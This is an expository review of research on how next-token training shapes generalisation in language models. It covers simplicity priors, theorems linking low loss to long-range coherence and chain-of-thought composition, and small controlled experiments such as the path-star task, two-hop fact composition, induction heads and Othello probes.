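Kᵢ, the Kolmogorov complexity of explanation i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose one explanation takes 200 bits, and another takes 210 and agrees with the first on every possible training string but predicts something different after "abaa". Training data cannot distinguish them, so the first always has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the initial weights matter less as data comes in, because the learner eventually observes which prediction was right. Here the learner never observes what follows "abaa", so the preference for short programs alone determines the prediction.

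No computer can run this learner. To find the shortest program for an explanation, it would have to check whether any shorter program also computes it, and some shorter programs run forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. A practical system can only approximate this learner, for instance by considering short programs and limiting how long each may run.

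Mészáros and colleagues argue that the ideal still helps to explain how real models learn. They trained a Transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. It first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this down to strings with equal numbers of each. They take the ordering rule to be simpler, so a learner that favours short programs would find it first. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another, that the model learned the ordering rule first because it reduces the loss more. The ordering rule helps at every b in the string, while the counting rule mainly helps to predict where the string ends.

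It is also unclear whether simplicity favours rule extrapolation. Consider two short programs for this language, neither obviously longer than the other. One writes b's until there are as many b's as a's. The other counts the a's before the first b and writes that many b's. After "abaa", the first program adds two b's, while the second stops because one a came before the first b and one b is already there.

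Which of two hypotheses has the shorter program may depend on the programming language, and this is a general problem for the theory. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen language. They propose measuring program length relative to the information a learner already has. They prove that another predictor can then beat the ideal learner only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. That is a good reason to call the ideal learner rational, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent behaves like that learner.

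### Low loss and longer continuations

The positive results address the concern that a model trained to predict one token at a time might still write incoherent paragraphs. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that a model with low enough loss avoids this, at least when continuing text from its training distribution.

The proof relies on a distinguisher, a program that takes some text and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 whenever the k tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. If no distinguisher up to a certain size and running time has an advantage above ε, the model's continuations are ε-indistinguishable from real text.

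The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a memory of it. Choose k, ε and the limits on the distinguisher. Pick a network size at random from a suitable range, find the network of that size with the lowest next-token loss, and do the same for a slightly larger size. With probability at least 0.9, the loss barely improves from the first size to the second, and the first network is then ε-indistinguishable from real text. Its size is at most of order

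(k² / ε⁴) × (ℓ + k)

where ℓ is the largest distinguisher allowed. The length of the documents doesn't appear in the formula.

Anyone who had a distinguisher with advantage α could use it to improve the model, by making every continuation that it marks with a 1 somewhat less likely and rescaling the rest. Cao and Vempala prove that this correction lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that a slightly larger network can carry it out. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k per token, no distinguisher with an advantage above ε can exist, even if nobody has looked for one or trained against it. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that improvement would have to be less than 0.000025 nats per token.

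When a model is already close to perfect, a more direct bound applies. The advantage is at most √(kδ/2), where δ is the model's excess loss per token. With k = 100, an excess of 0.0002 nats keeps every advantage at or below 0.1. Nobody can measure this excess, because the entropy of real text is unknown. The theorem instead relies on whether a larger network still improves the loss.

The theorem concerns the training distribution, and it depends most heavily on the assumption that training finds the best network of a given size. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find that network, and it didn't on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. The theorem also assumes that the text before the k tokens is real, so it doesn't apply to "abaa" and covers a model's continuation of its own writing only within the k-token window. Covering a whole 10,000-token answer would require setting k to 10,000,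 and the bound on the network's size grows with the cube of k.

A model can also fail at a rare task while the checker's advantage stays below ε, because the advantage is an average over positions. If sums appear at one position in 100,000, a model that gets every sum wrong gives an arithmetic checker an advantage of only 0.00001. Making ε small enough to rule out such a model would make the size bound 10¹⁶ times larger than it is at ε = 0.1.

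The bound on running time is far worse than the bound on size. It grows exponentially with k, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for some texts. Their example is a prompt asking for the prime factors of 49990139543. Someone writing such a text can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the next token is given the product first and has to factor it, which is a harder problem. They take factoring to be intractable when the number is the product of two large random primes, even though checking an answer is easy.

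### Familiar steps in a new chain

The result closest to OOD generalisation is in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026). In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German but has never seen English paired with German. It can still translate English into German by writing the French first, because it has already learned each step.

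Consider a task with T steps, each of which adds k tokens. Let Rᵢ be the model's average loss per token on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. Liang and colleagues prove that

R(new task) ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where R(new task) is the loss on the final answer and B is the largest loss a single token can have. (They cap the loss so that B is finite.) In words, the loss on the new task is at most a constant times the summed losses on its steps, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps.

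If the model's most likely token is wrong, the true token had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least log 2. The step's average loss over its k tokens is then at least (log 2)/k. A step with average loss Rᵢ therefore goes wrong with probability at most k × Rᵢ / log 2. The final answer can be wrong only if some step is the first to go wrong, so the sum of these probabilities bounds the risk of a wrong answer. The proof treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong too.

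Suppose a chain has 10 steps of 20 tokens each. If the loss on every step is 0.0001 nats per token, the chance of any mistake is at most 20 × 10 × 0.0001 / 0.693, or about 3%. At 0.01 nats per token, the same formula gives 289%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only for steps the model has learned almost perfectly.

This result partly addresses the old concern about compounding errors, because it holds when the model continues from its own output, even though the step losses come from teacher forcing. Errors still add up along the chain, and in the worst case the total grows in proportion to T. The error from limited training data grows more slowly, roughly as k√(T/n) for n examples of each step, because the same model learns from the examples of all the steps.

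The result assumes that the task as a whole shifts but its individual steps do not. Each step has to come from the same distribution in training as in the new task, and the text so far must contain everything the next step needs. Liang and colleagues also prove a version for unfamiliar steps, which adds a penalty to the bound for each one. The penalty is the largest gap between training loss and target loss that any model in the class could have. Non-identifiability can make this penalty enormous for a flexible network. If the class includes one model that adds short numbers perfectly and long ones terribly, the penalty for moving to long numbers is close to the maximum, whether or not the trained model behaves that way.

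In experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to short strings of symbols. The scores are percentages of correct final answers:

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
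| Three-step problems, answer only | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy. But accuracy in the first row, which is closest to the theorem's setting, fell much faster than it would have if all steps were equally familiar. A model that solves 92% of three-step problems, with the same risk of error at every step, should solve about 77% of nine-step problems, but the actual figure was 22%. This is probably because the written state lists all the remaining operations. A model trained on single steps has only seen lists of one operation, so a list of nine is unfamiliar from the first step. However, leaving out the state lowered accuracy in a related experiment, where models whose written steps omitted the current input and the remaining operations scored 68% on seven-step problems, compared with 85% for models that included them.

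"Familiar steps" is a stronger condition than it sounds, because a step can apply a familiar operation in an unfamiliar setting. The theorem also covers only supervised training, not RL.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss strongly favours an addition rule over 81 million memorised sums, but it does not distinguish addition from a rule that gives the same answers on every sum in the training text. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about people with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers don't show which operation they meant. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models and reports that models that score nearly perfectly on addition within their training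 distribution collapse outside it.

Like the sequence 2, 4, 8, the data fit rules other than addition, so a preference for addition has to come from something besides the data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems can't justify the first such preference either, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. Pre-training can therefore provide the inductive bias for a chatbot's later training stages, but it needs an inductive bias of its own.

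That bias has to come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser or the choice of data, and there is some evidence for each. In the rule-extrapolation tests, architectures with similar losses gave widely different results. Changing only the random seed moved the results of Reizinger and colleagues' Transformers between 34% and 63%, and adding a few examples of impossible prompts moved them to 0% or 83%. For the optimiser, Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. Training the larger network in the usual way led to a different solution with the same loss but less sensitivity to small changes in the weights, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

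Researchers disagree about whether a preference for simplicity connects these results. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reviews evidence that it might, including an experiment in which Transformers predicted the output of random computer programs better than other networks did. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that finding a bias towards simple functions is only a starting point for explaining why networks generalise. The sceptical view seems right for now, because "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what a particular network can easily compute.

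A low loss also doesn't determine how a model works internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models whose predictions have a small KL divergence but whose internal representations are very different. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model contains a general circuit. The optimistic version of the shared-feature account also has to assume that networks find general circuits more easily than rules that merely agree with them on the training text. This assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to the training objective. For example, the Transformers trained on random programs got worse at unfamiliar lengths, which other researchers have attributed to how those networks encode a token's position.

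## Small models trained under controlled conditions

The theorems don't establish which solution gradient descent finds. Researchers can test this by training small models from scratch on artificial data, which allows experiments that outsiders can't run on a commercial chatbot. Because the researchers know every training example, they can be sure that a test input is new. They can also change the loss, the architecture or the data while keeping everything else fixed, and repeat a run with different random seeds to see how much of the result is due to chance.

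These experiments are limited because their models are small and trained on only one kind of problem. A large model may succeed where a small one fails because it has already learned some of the steps from its varied pre-training. A controlled experiment can therefore show that next-token training can cause a certain failure or produce a general rule, but not how often either happens in a model trained on trillions of tokens of real text.

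### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path-finding task so that it contains only one hard choice. The map is a star, with several arms that lead out from a central start node and never branch. The model gets the map as a shuffled list of one-way links, together with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Here is a star with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
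- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt would list the links in random order (5→1, 9→4, 7→3, 1→8, 7→5, 3→9) and name 7 as the start and 4 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. Only one link leads into each node other than 7, so the path is easy to find by working backwards from 4 to 9, then 3, then 7.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model gets the true path so far whenever it predicts a node:

| True path so far | Next node | What the model needs to predict it |
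|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | The whole route back from the goal |
| 7, 3 | 9 | The link 3→9 |
| 7, 3, 9 | 4 | The link 9→4 |

The model needs to search only when choosing between 3 and 5. After that, it can look up the link that starts at the node it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

The lookup is easy to learn and predicts the later nodes perfectly, so the loss and gradient on those nodes fall to almost zero. Those nodes give the route between the first choice and the goal, so they could have helped the model learn the search. Once the lookup predicts them, only the first node is left to train the search, and it provides very little guidance. A model that guesses between two arms has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, at the first node. Learning one backward step correctly doesn't lower this loss while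 the other steps are still wrong, because the search then ends in an arbitrary place. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that gradient descent has to find all the steps at once. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations. They offer this argument as an intuition and have not proved that it describes gradient descent.

The researchers trained a small Transformer and a Mamba model from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. The training sets contained up to 200,000 stars. The models learned to solve the training examples, but on new stars they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Training the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes over the data didn't help. To check that the models relied on the lookup, the researchers supplied a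 randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed the arm from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

This failure is in-distribution. The test stars had the same number and length of arms as the training stars, and only the labels and the order of the links were new. Next-token training can therefore fail even without a shift in the input distribution, on a task that the same architectures can learn in another form.

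The failure also has a different cause from compounding error. A 1% chance of error at each token gives about an 87% chance of at least one error over 200 tokens, but only a 3% chance over the three predicted nodes in the example. The path-star models were wrong at least half the time, and their errors began at the first node. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair some compounding errors. In the path-star task, such a program could try one arm after another until it reached the goal, but it would then be doing the search instead of the model.

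### Fixes and a dispute over the cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their explanation by changing what the model had to predict. When they trained models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, each node followed from the previous one by a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, a form of multi-token prediction in which identical dummy tokens replace the true path in the input, so the model has to work out every node from the map alone. In most cases the models could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier stars they learned the task and solved new examples. One GPT-2 model learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards.

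Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that standard next-token training can learn the task after small changes to the data. Generating new stars throughout training, instead of reusing a fixed set, wasn't enough. But several other changes worked on small stars:

- hiding or replacing some of the true path in the input
- training on certain branching trees and testing on straight arms
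- naming a random node along the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths.

The model can still use the lookup when the goal is moved or the lengths are mixed, so the lookup can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they break the problem into smaller ones. If the goal in the example is 9 instead of 4, a single step back gives the right first node. A model can learn that single step first and then extend it to goals two or three steps away. When every goal is at the same distance, the training data contains no easy cases.

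Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that choosing an arm isn't the hard part. Before giving the path, models had to list the first and last nodes of every arm in pairs. This required no choice between arms, but only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify which nodes were first and which were last, but usually couldn't match the two ends of an arm. Frydenlund's fixes all stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, although no star had more than five arms.

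In an FAQ about the original paper, Nagarajan accepts that a model trained on mixed lengths should solve the task, and that the striking failure depends on arms that never branch, unlike language. Written-out reasoning or reinforcement learning could also help, but Nagarajan questions whether the latter can teach skills that a model lacks entirely, especially when rewards are rare. Some readers had objected that the chatbot they used solved the puzzle easily. Nagarajan replies that the experiment tested whether demonstrations of a new skill are enough to teach it through next-token training, which can't be tested on a chatbot that already has the skill. Nagarajan also makes a weaker claim about efficiency, that next-token training may waste guidance already in the data even if the model eventually recovers from the shortcut.

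The efficiency claim seems easier to defend than a general claim that next-token training can't teach planning. Changing the prediction targets fixed the failure on some of the same stars, so the objective was part of the cause. But next-token training succeeded when the data included easier cases, as ordinary text usually does. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculated that models trained on novels would fail to plan plots for the same reason. They did not test this, and Frydenlund's results make it less likely.

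This result partly supports both versions of the shared-feature account. The lookup helps at nearly every node and leaves little gradient for learning the search, much as brightness kept a network from learning the shapes of cats and dogs. With mixed lengths, however, a single backward step becomes useful in many examples, and the model can build a general search from it.

### Composing two facts

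*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could combine familiar facts in new ways, whereas the path-star experiments involved no new kind of input. The paper also compared training on every token with training on the answer alone.

The task uses two-hop questions. If Ann's mother is Beth and Beth was born in Cork, then the answer to "Where was Ann's mother born?" is Cork. Beth, whom the question doesn't name, is called the bridge. The model has to answer immediately, without writing "Beth" first.

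Zhang and Chen generated two separate worlds, A and B, each with 500 entities and 5,000 single facts. Both worlds used the same 50 relations, such as "mother" or "birthplace". The models trained on all 10,000 facts and on 10,000 two-hop sentences, which used only entities from A. The in-distribution test had 2,000 other two-hop questions about A, and the OOD test had 2,000 about B. The training data contained every fact needed for the B questions, but a model that had memorised answers, or had learned a second hop that worked only for A's entities, would fail on them.

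The next-token loss includes every token after the first, while the answer-only loss includes only the answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of having to predict the rest of the sentence. Some of those other tokens cannot be predicted with certainty. For example, the word after "Ann's mother's" could be any of her mother's ten relations.

The researchers first tried three existing designs: an ordinary eight-layer Transformer, a looped Transformer that runs the same four layers twice, and DiscoLoop, a looped model that feeds its predictions back in between the two passes. None ever got more than 1.2% of the OOD questions right under either loss, so the next-token loss is not the only obstacle.

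Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model turns its prediction of the bridge back into that token's embedding. The second pass can then look up a fact about Beth as if the text had named her. The table gives OOD accuracy, averaged over four or six runs:

| Model | Answer-only loss: peak | Answer-only loss: end | Next-token loss: peak | Next-token loss: end |
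|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-Q₀ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Baton-Q | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Baton-H | 1.00 | 0.96 or higher in every run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Baton-H shows most directly how predicting other tokens can interfere with computing the bridge. In that model, the same internal state must compute the bridge and predict the next word, which is a relation such as "birthplace". Removing that one target from the next-token loss raised average peak accuracy from 0.00 to 0.93, although accuracy later fell to 0.06. In Baton-Q₀, a separate state with no target of its own computes the bridge, so the two tasks don't interfere in the same way.

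Architecture also mattered, and Zhang and Chen give a reason for each failure. The ordinary Transformer uses different layers for the second hop, and those layers would need their own copy of every fact. The plain looped model passes the bridge on only inside a hidden state, but it never receives entities in that form when it reads single-fact sentences. DiscoLoop and Baton-Q let the second pass copy an answer from the first, so single facts about B no longer train the lookup that the second hop needs. To test the explanation about hidden states, Zhang and Chen made Baton-Q₀ pass on its raw hidden state instead of an embedding, and predicted that it would fail. Under answer-only training, its peak fell from 1.00 to 0.02, although it still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions.

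The amount of two-hop data may also matter. Zhang and Chen cite two earlier studies in which looped models did generalise after training on about 7 and 13 two-hop facts per single fact. Their own baselines trained on no more than four per single fact.

### Splitting the gradient

To find out what caused the decline under next-token training, Zhang and Chen split the gradient into three parts. For a single prediction, the gradient with respect to the model's token scores is q − e, where q is the probability the model gives to each token, and e is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. They rewrite this as

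q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

Here p_train is how often each token follows this text in the training set. The reference prediction, p_ref, comes from an ideal model that uses the facts but treats all entities alike.

Suppose "Ann's mother's" occurs in two training sentences, followed once by "birthplace" and once by "employer". Then p_train gives those two words 0.5 each, while p_ref gives 0.1 to each of Beth's ten relations. If the model gives "birthplace" a probability of 0.2 and that word comes next, its share of the gradient is

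0.2 − 1 = (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 1) = 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.8

A negative gradient means that training raises the word's score. The 0.1 term moves the model towards the general prediction. The −0.4 term moves it towards the accidental frequencies of this training set, and the −0.5 term is noise that depends on which of the two sentences happened to be used in training.

The accidental frequencies offer a real loss saving. A model that reproduced them would have a loss 2.03 nats lower per two-hop sentence than the ideal general predictor. If this reward for memorising caused the decline, removing it should have stopped the decline. The researchers did this by replacing the uncertain targets with probabilities, and obtained these average scores for Baton-Q₀:

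| Targets at the uncertain positions | What remains of the gradient there | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next tokens | All three parts | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training-set frequencies | Everything except the noise | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Reference predictions | Only the pull towards the general prediction | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| None (answer-only training) | Nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Removing the noise helped, but also removing the reward for memorising did not help further, and OOD accuracy still declined. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the reference predictions in single-fact sentences but trained only on the answer in two-hop sentences. All six runs then ended at 0.99 or higher. Training on the other words of two-hop sentences therefore reduced OOD accuracy even when the targets were free of noise and accidental frequencies.

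The damage was in the second hop. Late in training, the models still recalled every fact about B and usually found the right bridge. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 0.18. Zhang and Chen don't know how the extra targets change the second hop.

This is good evidence that next-token training can build a general circuit and then weaken it, but it comes from very small models and one sentence template. The contrast with answer-only training was less sharp with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token positions in a Transformer, because answer-only performance also fell, from a peak of 0.99 to 0.82. The training also made 3,000 passes over the same 20,000 sentences. Large-scale pre-training repeats most of its text far less, so a decline that takes many repetitions might not happen there.

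### Learning to copy

Next-token training can also shift a model from using a surface pattern to using a general rule. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, generated sequences of 64 tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice, surrounded by random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the OOD test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

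A two-layer Transformer first learned which tokens were common and predicted those whatever the context. This reduced its error on familiar sequences but not on the out-of-distribution test, where no token was more common than another. Later, its error on both dropped abruptly as it learned to copy from the earlier segment.

The copying rule depends on an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Suppose a sequence contains "K R T" and later "K R". In the first layer, each position receives information about the token before it, so the position of T contains a record of R. The second layer matches the current R with that record and copies T as its prediction. This procedure does not depend on which tokens are common or how long the segment is, so it also works on the OOD sequences.

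The error dropped at the same time as the weights changed to align the first layer's output with the input that the second layer responds to. A one-layer model trained on the same kind of sequences learned the token frequencies but never the rule. The variety of the data also mattered. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, models failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though they could memorise a small pool.

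The early pattern didn't stop the model from learning the rule here, contrary to the pessimistic version of the shared-feature account. This is probably because the early pattern leaves a lot of loss to reduce. Token frequencies predict a repeated segment badly, while the copying rule helps throughout the second occurrence of every segment. In the path-star task, by contrast, the lookup leaves almost no loss on the later nodes.

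There is some evidence that the same mechanism matters in large models. Disabling induction heads in pre-trained language models substantially reduced accuracy on prompts with strange symbols in place of ordinary names or labels, but not on the normal versions of those prompts.

### New maps and longer routes

A model can handle one kind of shift well and another badly, even within a single task. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) first trained an eight-layer Transformer on random walks over several grid maps, which taught it the places that were next to each other. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from one map of 2,000 places. The prompt gave a start and an end, and the model answered with a list of compass directions.

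The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had seen random walks but no shortest routes, provided the route was no longer than those in its training set. Accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, even on the training map.

Compounding error is an obvious suspect, since a longer route offers more chances to go wrong. Tong and colleagues checked this by cutting each long route in two and giving the model the halves as separate problems:

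| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model solves both halves separately | 85% | 80% |
| Model solves the whole route, if it can solve both halves | 81% | 59% |
| Model solves the whole route, over all routes | 77% | 53% |

The halves of the routes became only slightly harder to solve. Most of the drop came from routes that the model could solve in two pieces but not in one. It may fail on these for a reason similar to the one for long chains of operations in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. Although each move is familiar, the distance to the goal and the length of the answer are not.

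The choice of training data strongly affected how well the model did on new maps. With a small budget of examples, a training set with one solution to each of many questions led to 94% accuracy, compared with 82% for a set with fewer questions and 32 solutions to each. Including many different places in the questions was also important, because pairing the same few places in more ways couldn't make up for leaving the others out.

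Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much larger pre-trained model, on about 1,000 mathematics problems about gains. The model scored 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, 74% when they covered fewer sets with more problems each, and 72% when there were fewer problems with ten solutions each.

Changing the training data also improved accuracy on longer routes. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, at about 1% of the training set, raised accuracy on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the training set, and adding routes of 80 steps made accuracy worse. The remedy requires few added examples, but it isn't evidence of extrapolation, because the training set then included routes longer than those in the test.

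Replacing the next-token loss didn't solve the length problem. Tong and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct shortest route and 0 for anything else. It was more stable than supervised training over many passes, but never beat the best supervised model on new maps or longer routes. Sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest improved the scores of both kinds of model, but accuracy still fell with length. This is evidence against blaming the next-token loss alone, but it isn't conclusive, because the reinforcement learning runs started from a model already trained on next-token prediction and used the same short routes.

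The format of the training answers also matters. Tong and colleagues required models to give the route immediately. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that Transformers were substantially better at finding the lowest-weight path through a layered graph when their training answers included intermediate steps.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

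Tong and colleagues used one architecture for their route experiments. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared several on state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives. In their main task, the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by m. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. The general solution repeats the same step for each number, adding it to the current remainder and subtracting 5 if the result is 5 or more.

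A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has a fixed-size memory, which favours updating the remainder after each number. A Transformer can look back at the whole list, so it can learn a separate method for each length instead. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the preference for a repeatable step an "induction bias", by analogy with the induction step in a mathematical proof.

The study measured how many training examples each architecture needed to learn the task, using three learning rates and five random seeds for each size of training set. The table covers lists of 2 to 20 numbers. Dense-SSM is a recurrent design in which each input can change the whole memory.

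| Task | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, final answer only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| m = 5, running remainders written after the list | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| m = 5, a remainder given at each number | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

The models in each row had the same kind of data and the same targets, so the differences between them must come mainly from architecture. These differences also reflect in-distribution learning, because the test lists were no longer than the training lists.

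Ebrahimi and colleagues then asked whether learning one length helped with the others. They added up the examples needed to train a separate model for each length and divided the total by the number needed to train one model for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means learning one length helps with others. For m = 5 and lists of up to ten numbers, the ratio was 0.28 for Transformers that wrote out the running remainders, so a single Transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate ones together. The ratio for the recurrent networks was well above 1, except when they had to write the remainders after reading the whole list.

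The Transformers seem to have learned separate solutions even though a repeatable step would have lowered the loss at every length. This is a problem for the optimistic version of the shared-feature account. Being useful across many inputs is not enough for a feature to be learned if the architecture makes it harder to learn than several narrower ones.

On lists twice as long as any in training, the Transformers scored at or barely above chance in every setting. LSTMs trained with a remainder at each number were nearly always right, except in some settings where m was large and training had started with the shortest lists. The Transformers' failure may be partly due to their position embeddings. They followed the design of GPT-2, which normally learns a separate embedding for each position, so positions beyond the training length would have had untrained embeddings. Untrained embeddings can't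 explain why the Transformers needed so much more data at familiar lengths.

However, recurrent networks don't solve the problem in general. When LSTMs had to write the running remainders after reading the whole list, they needed 40 times as many examples as Transformers for lists of up to 20 numbers, and they failed on longer lists. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this is because a fixed-size memory makes it hard to recall the individual numbers. In the rule-extrapolation tests, too, the best architecture depended on the rule.

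## Tracing which parts of the training signal build which features

The loss at each position depends only on how well the model predicted the next token, yet trained Transformers often hold information there that doesn't help with that prediction. In "The soup was too hot", knowing that soup is food barely helps to predict "was". If a model still represents soup as food at the word "soup", another part of the training signal must have produced that feature.

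In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn split the gradient to find which parts of the training signal build which features. This is relevant to the optimistic version of the shared-feature account, which requires training to build features that also work where they reduce the loss little or not at all.

### Three routes for the gradient

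Pick one position in a text and one layer of the network. The network's internal state there is a list of numbers, and a feature is a weighted sum of them, for example one that is high for foods and low for everything else. The training signal can reach the feature by three routes:

- Direct learning. The state affects the prediction of the very next token, so the loss on that token shapes it.
- Pre-caching. Later positions can look back at the state through attention, so their losses shape it too. Marking soup as food helps to predict "hot" three tokens later.
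- Circuit sharing. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position. If marking foods lowers the loss somewhere else, the weights that do it there also do it here.

To separate the routes, the researchers compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with the chosen state frozen, so that no gradient can pass through it. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on the prediction made at position j, and fⱼ the same gradient with the state at position i frozen. Then

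direct = gᵢ − fᵢ

pre-cached = sum over later positions j of (gⱼ − fⱼ)

shared = sum over all positions j of fⱼ

Predictions made before position i can't depend on the state at i, so gⱼ and fⱼ are equal there. Adding the three parts cancels the f terms and leaves the full gradient, so the split is exact. It divides the signal by where it comes from, whereas Zhang and Chen's split in the two-hop experiments divided it by what the model learns from the targets.

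Measuring how much each part contributed to a feature takes two training runs. The first produces a finished model, in which the researchers locate the feature. The second repeats the first exactly, with the same random seed and order of data. At each step they calculate

mismatch = ½ × (feature value now − feature value in the finished model)²

and work out how much each part of the weight update shrinks it. The total over the run is that part's influence. A positive influence means that this part pushed the network towards the finished feature, and a negative one means that it pushed the network away.

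### Training without pre-caching or sharing

Rofin and colleagues first removed the routes one at a time on two toy tasks. Each sequence has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the first ten are random. In Majority, the last ten come from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they come from whichever tokens most often followed the token "A". No feature can help predict the random half, so anything useful the model computes there must come from pre-caching or sharing.

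To remove pre-caching, they used "myopic" training, which Wu, Morris and Levine proposed in 2024. Later positions can still read earlier states, but their losses can't change how the network computes those states. To remove sharing between the two halves, they gave each half its own weights. The table shows accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Task | Normal training | No sharing between halves | No pre-caching | Neither |
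|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one step, because the model can count the earlier tokens directly at the tenth position. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, much like an induction head, because the first layer has to mark each token that comes after an "A" before the second layer can count the marked ones. Marking a token doesn't help with the prediction at that token, so without pre-caching the loss doesn't reward it. Sharing can't produce the feature either, because it only spreads features that the loss already rewards at some position.

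Sharing weights may also have a downside. In Conditioned Majority, the feature was easier to read from the model with separate weights than from the normal one. Rofin and colleagues suspect that signals from the second half led the normal model to a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut. If so, sharing can spread shortcuts as well as general circuits.

### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

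Othello is a board game in which two players take turns to place discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Researchers use the game to study whether a next-token predictor builds a "world model", an internal record of the situation that produced the text. In 2022, Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, a Transformer they trained on 20 million games written as lists of squares, such as D3 and E3, without giving it the board or the rules.

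Nevertheless, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the model on 1,000 random games and found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions. The paper also reports that a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the model's internal state, identified with 99% accuracy whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held a disc of the opponent. Assuming that discs never change colour already gives the right answer for many squares, but the probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so the model must be tracking the colour changes.

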